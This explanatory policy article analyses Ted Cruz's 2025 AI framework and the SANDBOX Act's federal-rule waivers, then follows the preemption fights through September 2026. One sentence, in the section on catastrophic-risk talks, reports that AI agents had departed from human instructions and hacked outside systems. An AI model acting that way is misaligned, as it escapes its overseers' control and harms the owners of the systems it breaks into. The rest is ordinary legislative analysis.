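# Ted Cruz's September 2025 legislative framework for American leadership in AI

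## What did Cruz release in September 2025, and why then?

On 10 September 2025 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, released *A Legislative Framework for American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an outline of the AI laws he wanted Congress to write. Its five "pillars" are innovation, free speech, state and foreign regulation, harmful uses of AI, and human dignity. He released one bill with it, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which would let a company working with AI ask for a waiver that exempts it from a specific federal rule or modifies the rule for it.

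An outline from Cruz carried weight because he chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Senate sends each new bill to a committee according to its subject (Oleszek 2021, *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*). Commerce's subjects include transport, most consumer products, technology policy and technical standards (Budget Counsel, *Rule 25 Standing Committees*), which cover much of what an AI law would affect. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, reports that about 37% of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress fall under Cruz's committee, compared with 16% for the next busiest. The chairman largely decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. A bill without a markup rarely goes further. Cruz will lose this control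 when Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, take over. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, give the date as 3 January 2027.

### An outline and a bill

A bill is the proposed text of a law. Senators can amend it line by line, and it becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. In an outline, a lawmaker describes to colleagues what a bill should achieve. Congress can't enact an outline, and exactly what it would permit or forbid is unclear until someone drafts the text.

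Cruz's supporters recognized that most of the framework was not yet legislation. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes it as "not a formal bill" and as a prompt for later ones. In *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, Erwin writes that only the sandbox bill existed in writing and that the rest were broad principles. He expected these to become legislation soon, perhaps as a single package. Cruz offered the framework to colleagues as "a starting point for discussion".

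The bill is named after the regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets firms test products under supervision for a limited time with some rules relaxed. Cruz proposed a federal version for AI. Britain started a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release announcing the framework, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. More than fifty countries have used sandboxes for financial services.

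### Why September

Cruz had already announced an upcoming bill with a "regulatory sandbox for AI" at a Senate hearing in May 2025, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. He also said he wanted to repeat the light regulation of the early internet.

Over the summer, Cruz tried a more direct approach, backing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a Republican budget bill. This would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

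Three weeks later, on 23 July, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that annotated the plan, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan restricted states less than the moratorium would have. The Institute for Law & AI read it as a retreat from sweeping preemption because it proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules but otherwise left room for state law. The plan also gave presidential backing to Cruz's idea of sandboxes. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, describes sandboxes in which companies would test new tools and commit to sharing data and results.

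By September, Cruz had lost the July vote, and a White House document had recommended the least contentious part of his programme. He kept state laws as the framework's third pillar, but the only text he had ready deals with federal rules and doesn't touch state law. Given the July defeat, the decision to put federal rules first looks deliberate.

Cruz timed the framework's release for the morning of a subcommittee hearing on the Action Plan. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), lists one witness, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which would run Cruz's sandbox. Cruz asked him whether the United States could beat China without action by Congress. Kratsios answered that the executive branch could do only so much alone. As a precedent, he said that Trump signed an executive order on AI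 in 2019 and Congress wrote many of its activities into law the next year. On sandboxes, he cited a pilot programme for drones from Trump's first term, which he said produced the data for a later federal rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight.

Kratsios endorsed the idea of a sandbox law and said he was "very excited" to work on one, but he did not go through Cruz's text. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether someone at the White House would be saying yes or no to companies every day, he said the agencies would make those decisions. His answer did not quite match Cruz's bill, which gives OSTP the final decision on appeals. No one from outside the government testified.

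### The five pillars

Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* described the release as "broad strokes" with a draft bill attached. The items below follow that article and the framework headings Kraus quotes.

| Pillar | Items |
|---|---|
| Unleash American innovation and long-term growth | A federal regulatory sandbox (the SANDBOX Act); faster permits for AI infrastructure; federal datasets opened for AI training |
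| Protect free speech in the age of AI | An end to government censorship, including "jawboning" (official pressure on private companies to suppress lawful speech); new AI goals for the National Institute of Standards and Technology; resistance to foreign censorship of Americans |
| Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation | Federal standards that head off burdensome state rules; resistance to excessive foreign regulation of Americans |
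| Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans | Protection against impersonation scams and fraud; wider use of the principles of the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on intimate images posted without consent, to protect schoolchildren |
| Defend human value and dignity | More weight for bioethics in federal policy; opposition to AI-driven eugenics |

Only one of the framework's roughly dozen items had bill text, and the others vary in clarity. Faster permitting is a familiar request with a known set of laws to amend. The federal standard is much less clear. Roll Call noted that Cruz did not say at the hearing what it would contain, and a standard that displaces state law could be strict, weak or nearly empty. Kraus also found the schoolchildren item unclear, because the Take It Down Act already covers sexually explicit deepfakes of children. Items with little detail can still become bills later,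 as the dignity pillar did in July 2026, when Cruz and the Democrat Raphael Warnock proposed a commission on the subject, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*.

### Permits and data

Two items under the first pillar concern the physical resources and information that AI companies need, not the sandbox.

Large data centres need a lot of electricity, and the power plants and transmission lines that supply it often need federal permits and environmental reviews before construction can start. Cruz wants to speed up that process. The administration was already working on this. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists lighter environmental permitting for data centres and related energy projects among the plan's measures, and Trump signed an executive order on data centre permits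 the day the plan was released. Congress had also been moving in this direction under both parties. Kraus mentions one law that lets energy projects pay a fee for a shorter environmental review and another that exempted subsidised chip factories from some environmental requirements.

It is unclear how far Cruz would go beyond this. Erwin would curtail some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority so that small reactors could come online, and would approve more gas and oil projects, but these are a supporter's ideas about what Cruz left unspecified. Democrats at the hearing worried about the effects on everyone else. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked how the administration would protect groundwater and the Great Lakes while it loosened rules under the Clean Water Act. Kratsios replied that any change would go through public comment, which doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection.

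In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) still asked Congress for faster permits, and added a request that residential customers not pay more for electricity because of new data centres. Letting data centres generate their own power on site is one way to meet both goals. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) connects that idea with the DATA Act, a bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton.

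The dataset item addresses a different shortage, that of training data. Developers need huge quantities of text, images or records to train a model, and much of the best material belongs to publishers who want payment for it. Federal agencies hold a great deal of data that no publisher owns. Erwin sees the non-sensitive parts of census data, personnel records, military and veterans' hospital files and National Institutes of Health holdings as a partial way around the copyright fight. But hospital and personnel files are among the most sensitive records a government keeps. Before any developer saw them, somebody would have to decide what to remove and check that nobody could reconstruct it.

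Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, doubted that this administration could be trusted with the job. He pointed to the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, who had recently resigned over how the administration handled data. Kratsios said that data protection was "critically important", and Peters told him to demonstrate it.

### The argument from competition with China

Cruz based his case for the whole framework on the race with China to lead in AI. At the hearing he argued that the country that leads in developing AI will shape how the world uses and governs it. If China leads, he said, the world risks "an order built on surveillance and coercion".

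Kratsios gave the more concrete account of why a technology would carry its maker's values. Countries that adopt AI buy a "stack" of chips, models and applications, and local developers then build on it. If the American stack becomes standard, a hospital system or tax office abroad will run on American models, and if it does not, on Chinese ones. He had seen something similar happen with telecoms, when he toured foreign ministries to warn about the Chinese supplier Huawei and had trouble winning support for Western alternatives. The Action Plan treats political content as a real property of models. CSET notes that the plan directs federal testers to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives.

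This argument is stronger for what chatbots say than for surveillance, because a government can use American chips to watch its citizens. Kratsios told the same hearing about deals to supply American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy. American leadership gives Washington some leverage over such buyers, but it does not by itself make their countries freer.

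The claim that China is the rival is easier to defend. Later that month, Cruz cited a Chinese plan from the summer of 2025 to embed AI in 90% of the economy, as part of a goal of dominance by 2030, in his RealClearWorld op-ed *Will AI's Future be American?* Kratsios testified that a comfortable American lead in 2020 had shrunk significantly by 2024.

Cruz then argues from history that heavy regulation slows the leader down. He writes that in the 1990s both parties chose a light touch for the internet and rejected "undue restrictions", which led to decades of American dominance. He contrasts this with Europe in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a digest of two conference appearances, where he says that the American and EU economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He adds that a light touch would not leave people unprotected,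 because criminal, contract, negligence and consumer protection law already applies to AI. He concludes that Congress should remove obstacles and add few new rules.

The last step of Cruz's argument is weak. Even if the race is real and the stakes are what he says they are, it does not follow that fewer rules would win it, and Kraus gives examples of rules that help. The CHIPS Act, a complicated subsidy law with many conditions, strengthened the American position. Cotton's proposed Chip Security Act would regulate advanced chips by requiring location tracking, to keep them out of China. The Institute for Law & AI also counts restricting rivals' access to chips among the effective ways to stay ahead. Kraus suggests that safety requirements might even speed adoption if they make people trust the products. If competition is the test, research funding has to count as well as regulation. Baldwin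 said at the hearing that the administration had cancelled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in health research grants, and she thought talk of AI leadership meant little in light of those cuts.

The history is also more complicated than Cruz suggests. Kraus points out that in the 1990s the United States sued Microsoft under antitrust law and passed a children's online privacy act. He also notes that most of the major EU technology rules came long after the large American companies had become dominant, so the rules don't explain that dominance well. Cruz himself attributes the growth gap to the shale boom as well as technology.

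Supporters can point to the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future*, which argues that the freedom to launch products without prior approval made the difference, and that Europe has almost no major digital companies to show for its approach. Kraus grants part of this. Where no EU-wide policy exists, a European firm that wants to grow may face 27 national sets of rules, which is a real handicap. More recently, in a 2025 survey commissioned by a trade association, 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, against 44% of American developers. That fits Cruz's argument, but the gap is modest, the sponsor has an interest in the result, and product delays don't by themselves show that Europe is losing a race.

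A better argument for Cruz's bill, and one that barely depends on China, is that many federal rules are out of date. R Street cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. Some of those rules make assumptions that AI has made untrue, such as that every vehicle has a human driver, and they impose costs without protecting anyone. Kraus agrees that such rules need attention, but argues that a self-driving car probably needs a new standard in place of the old one. The SANDBOX Act would let Congress either amend a rule or repeal it, but Kraus argues that it does nothing to favour amendment.

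## How would the SANDBOX Act waive federal rules, and is it safe?

Under the SANDBOX Act, a company that uses AI could ask the government to exempt it from a particular federal rule for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The agency that enforces the rule would decide first. If it refused, the company could appeal to the director of the president's science office (OSTP), who could grant the waiver anyway. Whether this is safe depends mostly on who reviews an application and which harms they must consider. The text Cruz introduced, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), is specific about both.

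### Who could apply, and for what

Any business under US jurisdiction could apply for a waiver, including a foreign firm that planned to set up an American business within 180 days of signing its waiver agreement. The OSTP Director could also apply on his own initiative to waive any rule if he thought doing so would advance AI in the United States. If an agency granted the Director's application, he would publish the waiver and other companies could ask to use it, so it would work much like an exemption for a whole industry.

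The bill would let applicants seek waivers of "covered provisions", which are agency rules, guidance, bulletins and FAQs, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to write. Independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission count as agencies. Applicants could not get waivers of laws passed by Congress or of state laws.

Some opponents have missed this limit. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labour, consumer, environmental and other groups, wrote to congressional leaders that the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation" covering an AI company. The National Consumer Law Center, which signed the letter, describes it as opposing waivers of "federal law". The limit gives only partial protection, because Congress often tells an agency to set a safety threshold and lets the agency choose the number. After a waiver, the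 statute would still stand, but the company could ignore the agency's number.

The bill defines AI business very broadly. Any product that "uses or contains, in whole or in part" an AI system qualifies, as does any business model or production method that uses one. A meat-packing plant that grades carcasses with an AI camera would qualify. The plant would have to explain why it needed the waiver, but the waived rule would not have to concern AI. Supporters and critics largely agree about this breadth. Meta praised the bill's "broad scope". *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the bill a mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

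### A lender applies

OSTP has asked businesses which federal rules hold back AI. According to Kraus, the US Chamber of Commerce answered that the government should relax the requirement for lenders to explain why they refused someone credit. Some AI models are so hard to interpret that a lender can't reliably give those reasons. A lender with such a model might apply for a waiver under the SANDBOX Act.

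The lender would name Regulation B, which agencies enforce under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the rule it wants waived. It would describe the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plan for reducing them, and disclose any criminal convictions of its senior managers. The review period would start once the application was complete.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
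| Director sends the application to the agency | 14 days | 14 |
| Agency decides | 90 days | 104 |
| One extension, at the agency's request | 30 days | 134 |
| Director supplies a written agreement after approval | 45 days | 179 |

The waiver would take effect once the lender, the Director and the head of the agency had signed the agreement. If the agency would approve the plan only with better safeguards, it could recommend them. The lender would then have 60 days to revise its application, and the agency another 60 to reconsider. If the agency refused, the lender could appeal, and the Director would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. A straightforward approval would take up to six months, and a successful appeal about eight, plus the time the lender spent writing the appeal.

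Even with the waiver, the lender would have to explain its refusals, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B and its official commentary add details, such as how a lender that uses a scoring system should choose which reasons to list. An agency could waive those details but not the statutory requirement, so Congress would have to amend the Act to give the Chamber everything it asked for.

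Other requests fit the SANDBOX Act better. Kraus reports that Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from its 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. Guidance is a covered provision under the Act, so a bank could apply for that waiver.

After two years, the lender could ask for a renewal, up to four times. The agency would have no say in renewals. The Director would have to renew unless circumstances had materially changed or the lender had broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach. The programme would end 12 years after the Director set it up.

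### What would protect the public

At the September 2025 hearing, Cruz said the sandbox was "not a free pass" and that people using AI would follow the same laws as everyone else, according to the Senate Commerce Committee transcript. That is true of statutes but not of the waived rules, because a waiver exempts its holder from a rule that its competitors must still follow.

Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency must weigh the benefits of a waiver against the risks and consult industry and technical experts before approving it. A company that receives a waiver must notify the Director and the agency within 72 hours of any incident that harms consumers. It must keep records and file reports near the start, middle and end of the first two years. It must also disclose publicly that it is in the programme, that it remains liable for damage and, where relevant, that the product is in testing and may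 not work as intended.

The Coalition's letter called the public notice inadequate. A borrower scored by a model might never see the notice on the lender's website, and the bill does not require the borrower's consent. The letter was also right that agencies need not consult the people at risk. But it went too far in describing the notice as the bill's only protection for consumers, because each company's agreement must also include terms to reduce the risks the agency identified.

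Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or for a court order, but this safeguard is incomplete. The clause doesn't mention punitive damages or workers. And if a lawsuit depends on the company having broken a rule, a waiver of that rule could remove the grounds for the lawsuit, even though the consumer keeps the right to sue.

Protection is weakest for products that turn out to be dangerous after launch. The Director could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its agreement, and only after giving it at least 30 days to comply. The agency could not revoke the waiver, so if it wanted an emergency stop, it would have to get one written into the agreement at the start.

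### If the agency is silent or refuses

Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, a statement by the consumer advocacy group, warned that companies would receive waivers automatically if an agency did not act within 90 days. The bill does not go quite that far. If the agency misses the deadline, the Director must presume that it does not object and "may proceed" with the application. He could still turn the application down, but if he did not, the company could get its waiver without a decision from the agency that knows the rule best.

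The deadline is there because few companies would apply if agencies could delay decisions indefinitely. Arm, the chip designer, endorsed the bill because a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. Congress could keep the time limit and treat an agency's failure to respond as a refusal, but this would change little as long as the company could appeal to the same Director.

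The bigger problem is the appeal, which lets the Director overrule agencies. Public Citizen called this power unprecedented, and some conservatives dislike it too. American Thinker's *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025), an opinion piece in a conservative magazine, objected to giving such unilateral power to an official with "longstanding ties to Big Tech" and preferred state sandboxes. At the hearing, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat whose state had just launched its own AI sandbox, doubted that OSTP should run a federal one, "if we need one at all". Kratsios, the current Director, assured senators that agencies would decide, but under Cruz's bill they make only the first decision.

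As Kraus notes, the Director would even rule on appeals over applications he had submitted himself, which is hard to justify. An agency head might be able to block a waiver, since it needs their signature even after an appeal and the bill has no procedure for an agency head who refuses to sign. But most agency heads answer to the same president as the Director, so this is a weak safeguard.

Courts might not be much of a check either. The bill lists the decisions that people could challenge as final agency actions, including an agency's recorded decision and the Director's renewals. The list omits the Director's rulings on appeal and waivers that take effect because an agency did not respond. Anyone challenging those would first have to persuade a judge that general administrative law allows the case.

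Supporters want the bill to put this pressure on agencies. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accurately said the bill "flips the burden onto regulators". To refuse a waiver, an agency would have to explain how granting it could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why partial approval would not work. This requirement is useful when an agency defends an obsolete rule out of habit, the problem that the R Street Institute stresses. It is less useful for a new product, because the agency may have no data to estimate the likelihood of harm.

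### Which harms count

Agencies must consider risks to health and safety, risks of economic damage, and risks of unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A house fire would count, but an emptied bank account or an overpriced loan probably would not, even though most of the harm a lender can do is financial.

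The category of unfair practices closes part of the gap. The bill adopts the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, which treats monetary loss as a form of injury. But an unintended error in a lender's model may be neither legally unfair nor legally deceptive. The list also omits discrimination and loss of privacy as harms in their own right. The endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, Cruz's collection of supporters' statements, do not discuss the definition.

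The bill's definition of a health and safety risk is a poor fit for the most advanced AI systems, because the risk must be "likely" to cause death, injury or a substantial effect on health. Safety advocates often worry about improbable but enormous disasters, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon, and an agency would struggle to fit such a risk into the definition. Few federal rules target advanced models today, so the immediate effect would be small. But the bill also covers rules that agencies write later. If an agency began to require safety tests for powerful models, developers could apply for waivers from the first day unless Congress had exempted the tests.

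### Favours for friends

A waiver is worth most to a company whose competitors don't have one, so companies would have a reason to court the officials who grant waivers. Goodwin (2025), policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, describes the bill in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* as deregulation used for "dispensing political favors", part of a wider pattern of the Trump administration exempting individual firms from rules. The Coalition called the bill "yet another handout to Big Tech". Its co-signers included the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies.

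These critics describe a risk of corruption rather than actual cases, since nobody has yet received a waiver under the bill. The risk is real, because the text contains no conflict-of-interest rule for the Director and doesn't require him to treat similar applicants alike. It does require a yearly report to Congress that names every company with a waiver and counts how often each rule has been waived, so favouritism could come to light, but perhaps a year late. The Director would have to publish notice of waivers granted on his own applications in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Extending that requirement to every waiver would be an easy improvement.

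Meta responds to this worry by saying that the programme's breadth would let many kinds of business benefit, "not just a select few". Rivals could apply for the same waiver, but large companies can more easily afford lawyers. The bill does let the Director help applicants complete the forms.

### From temporary waiver to permanent repeal

Every May, the Director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend. Any member could introduce a resolution to enact some or all of those changes. Committees would have ten legislative days to act before losing control of the resolution, and the House would debate it for two hours. The president would still have to sign the resolution.

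Kraus reads this procedure as ruling out the filibuster, the delaying tactic that in practice means most Senate bills need 60 votes. The text does rule out a filibuster on the motion to take up the resolution, but it doesn't limit the Senate debate that follows, which may leave opponents some room for delay.

The list is supposed to name rules that companies in the sandbox have operated safely without. But the Director must also list any rule he thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason", with a brief rationale, even if no company has tested operating without it. He must also explain why Congress should amend or repeal rules that agencies had refused to waive. It is unclear whether the fast track covers untested rules, because the bill limits it to rules identified under the paragraph about safe operation. The drafting of that paragraph is rough, since it refers to the sandbox by a section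 number, 5107(b), that does not appear elsewhere in the bill.

Much of the evidence about rules that companies had tested would come from the companies' own reports, and the bill requires no independent evaluation. The Coalition concluded that temporary exemptions would become permanent based on limited information. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, supports the bill because it expects a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way" and a quick way for Congress to get rid of them.

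### How far industry's support goes

Cruz's long list of supporters includes some that stopped short of endorsing the bill, which leaves them room to ask for changes. Arm and Dell backed it directly. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, welcomed its introduction and its aim of regulatory flexibility. The Chamber of Commerce praised Cruz for recognising the value of sandboxes, then called for "a well-designed national framework". The Business Software Alliance (BSA) wrote that sandboxes "can be valuable tools" and thanked him for speeding up consideration of them. Microsoft said it looked forward to working with the committee.

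The bill would require the Director to share information with state sandboxes and accept joint applications, but it would not suspend any state law. Both camps also misdescribe its effect on state law. The Coalition called it "a moratorium by another name", and Alliance for the Future, a supporter, said it would help avoid a patchwork of state laws.

### What earlier sandboxes have shown

The best evidence comes from Britain. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli and three other economists, compared financial technology firms that entered the British sandbox with firms that did not. After entry, participants raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising capital at all rose by 50%. Investors apparently valued the regulator's scrutiny or greater certainty about the rules.

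This supports the claim that a sandbox can help young companies, but it measures funding, not customer safety. The British programme also differs from Cruz's in the way that matters most to his critics. The financial regulator runs it, chooses the firms and sets the terms of each test, and no outside office can overrule the regulator on a company's behalf.

There is less American evidence. Utah and Texas have AI programmes, but both are new. The Texas law took effect only in January 2026, and it generally limits tests to 36 months, while Cruz's bill could allow ten years. The drone pilot that Kratsios cited at the hearing is the closest federal precedent, but it led to a new rule, not a repeal.

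### Where the bill stands

Cruz introduced the bill on 10 September 2025 without a co-sponsor, and the Senate referred it to his own committee the same day. Legisletter's bill-tracker entry, *S. 2750*, still listed that referral as the latest action in May 2026. The Coalition addressed its December 2025 letter to House leaders as well but named no House version of the bill.

The sandbox idea has spread beyond Cruz's bill. In August 2026 the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Congress opposing an "AI Sandbox" provision in the CLARITY Act, a separate bill on cryptocurrency markets. The same month, the Hoover Institution's *Arizona Rep. Schweikert Convenes Hoover Experts To Explore Use Of Regulatory Sandboxes* reported a House Republican's interest in the idea. The SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Cruz could reintroduce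 it, but Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, so a Democrat will chair the committee that would have to take it up.

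## Would the framework replace state AI laws with a national standard?

Cruz wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a national standard, but nothing he released in September 2025 would have done so. The SANDBOX Act would not change state laws. The framework's third pillar calls for federal standards to prevent burdensome state rules, but it doesn't specify what those standards would require.

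That gap matters because a national standard can work in two ways. Congress can set a floor that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, or a ceiling, as with nutrition labels, where states can't require a different label. A floor would leave differing state laws in place, so Cruz presumably wants a ceiling. How well that protects people depends on how strict Congress makes it.

The pillar's call to "counter excessive foreign regulation of Americans," quoted by Roll Call, is even vaguer. Congress can't repeal a European law, so it would need another tool, such as trade pressure, and it is unclear which one Cruz has in mind. An American company selling in Europe would still have to follow European rules there, whatever Congress did about state laws.

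### How the moratorium lost 99 to 1

Earlier in 2025, Cruz had backed a moratorium that would have preempted state AI laws without setting a federal standard. It began in the House version of the budget bill. In the Senate, Cruz made it a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in the bill, which needed only a simple majority to pass.

Cruz still needed nearly every Republican vote. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worked with him on a softer version, a five-year pause that exempted some laws on child safety and on copying a person's voice or likeness. She then opposed it because she thought the exemptions were too weak and wanted Congress to pass its own protections before it stopped states from enforcing theirs. Tennessee had banned unauthorised AI imitations of musicians' voices in 2024, so her own state had a law at risk. Other Republicans objected that the moratorium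 violated states' rights, and 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it.

The vote understates support for preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the deal with Blackburn collapsed, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. The Senate refused to preempt state laws with nothing in their place, but it did not vote on whether to replace them with a serious federal standard.

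### Whom does a patchwork hurt?

At the September 2025 hearing, Kratsios called the varying state laws "anti-innovation" and said they made it extraordinarily difficult to offer a product across the country. He also said they gave "more power" to the biggest technology companies, which have the resources to comply. He was less definite about preemption itself, calling it "something to look at closely".

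Kratsios has a point about company size. Working out what fifty states require costs a company with twenty employees about as much as one with 100,000, so the burden is far greater for the small company. But this is only a problem if the state laws cover small companies. California's SB 53, which the governor signed later that month, puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has little to do under such a law. Kratsios's argument is stronger against state laws on how businesses use AI, such as in hiring, because those can apply to much smaller firms.

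If a patchwork of state laws favours large tech companies, it is a little odd that they want to be rid of it. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Google and Meta among others, applauded Cruz's plan. This doesn't refute Kratsios, because a company can dislike a cost even when it hurts rivals more. But it suggests that large firms expect to gain more from lighter rules than they would lose to new competitors.

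Blackburn gave the main reply at the same hearing, saying that states had acted because Congress "has proven incapable of passing legislation" to protect creative work from infringement when developers train AI on it. If Congress cancels the state laws and then fails to pass its own, as its record suggests it might, people will lose the protection they had.

Cruz answers that existing law already covers AI. But contract law, negligence law and much of consumer protection law are almost entirely state law. They would still protect people only if a preemption clause exempted them, and Cruz has not supplied one. These laws also mostly help after someone has been hurt, which is inadequate if the harm is very large.

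In the Senate Commerce Committee transcript of that hearing, Tammy Baldwin's opening statement asked for "clear guardrails" through policy and strong oversight, and Maria Cantwell's praised standards as a way for the industry to move fast. Neither Democrat defended state law for its own sake. A year later, Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That leaves room for a deal, but Republicans would have to accept much stricter federal rules than the framework implied.

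### From the defence bill to the House draft

House Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the defence bill, which attracts largely unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in early December 2025 after members of both parties objected.

On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to recommend a federal law.

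In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving states free to enforce general laws such as those against fraud.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a 269-page bill dated 4 June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the bill would have imposed federal duties on companies during the freeze.

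Even so, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described how the draft also exposed a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

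On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It would scale developers' duties to their size and set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary listed avoiding a patchwork of state regulations among the bill's purposes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

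In the Senate, Cruz scheduled a markup before the August recess, then cancelled it. He said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### The catastrophic-risk talks

Pressure on Congress grew in September 2026, after AI agents had departed from human instructions and hacked outside systems, and while researchers who had left leading companies were warning the public about AI. On 11 September, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described a bill that Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

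The bill would apply only to the most advanced models. Their developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon. The negotiators had not settled any of these terms or published a text.

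Cruz's position changed considerably in a year. None of the framework's five pillars concerns catastrophic risk, and he did not raise it when he presented them at the 2025 hearing. The closest he came was the fourth pillar, where his examples were fraud and scams, particularly against older people. He said then that the list was not exhaustive, so adding to it later was not a contradiction. But a government power to stop a product before release is hard to reconcile with the light-touch approach to the 1990s internet that he had praised.

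The preemption in the talks was also much narrower than the moratorium. States would lose their laws on particular catastrophic risks but would presumably keep laws on other matters, such as hiring algorithms. In return, their residents would get a federal rule on the same risks. This partly answers Blackburn's objection, provided the federal rule is strong enough.

Senators disagreed about model testing. Cantwell, who had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. Klobuchar also said developers should have to work with government experts to test their models. Stan thought the disagreement was over who would run the tests. Without outside tests, the government would depend heavily on a developer's own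 account of its model when deciding whether to block it. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year, but expected "a rocky road ahead".

Other Republican leaders did not help much. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Thune was not sure the bill he was negotiating would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not see a solution that would reach a vote. Time was also short, since the House planned to meet for only one week before the November election.

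The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

### Why Cruz blocked Warner's bill

Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it, and Cruz did.

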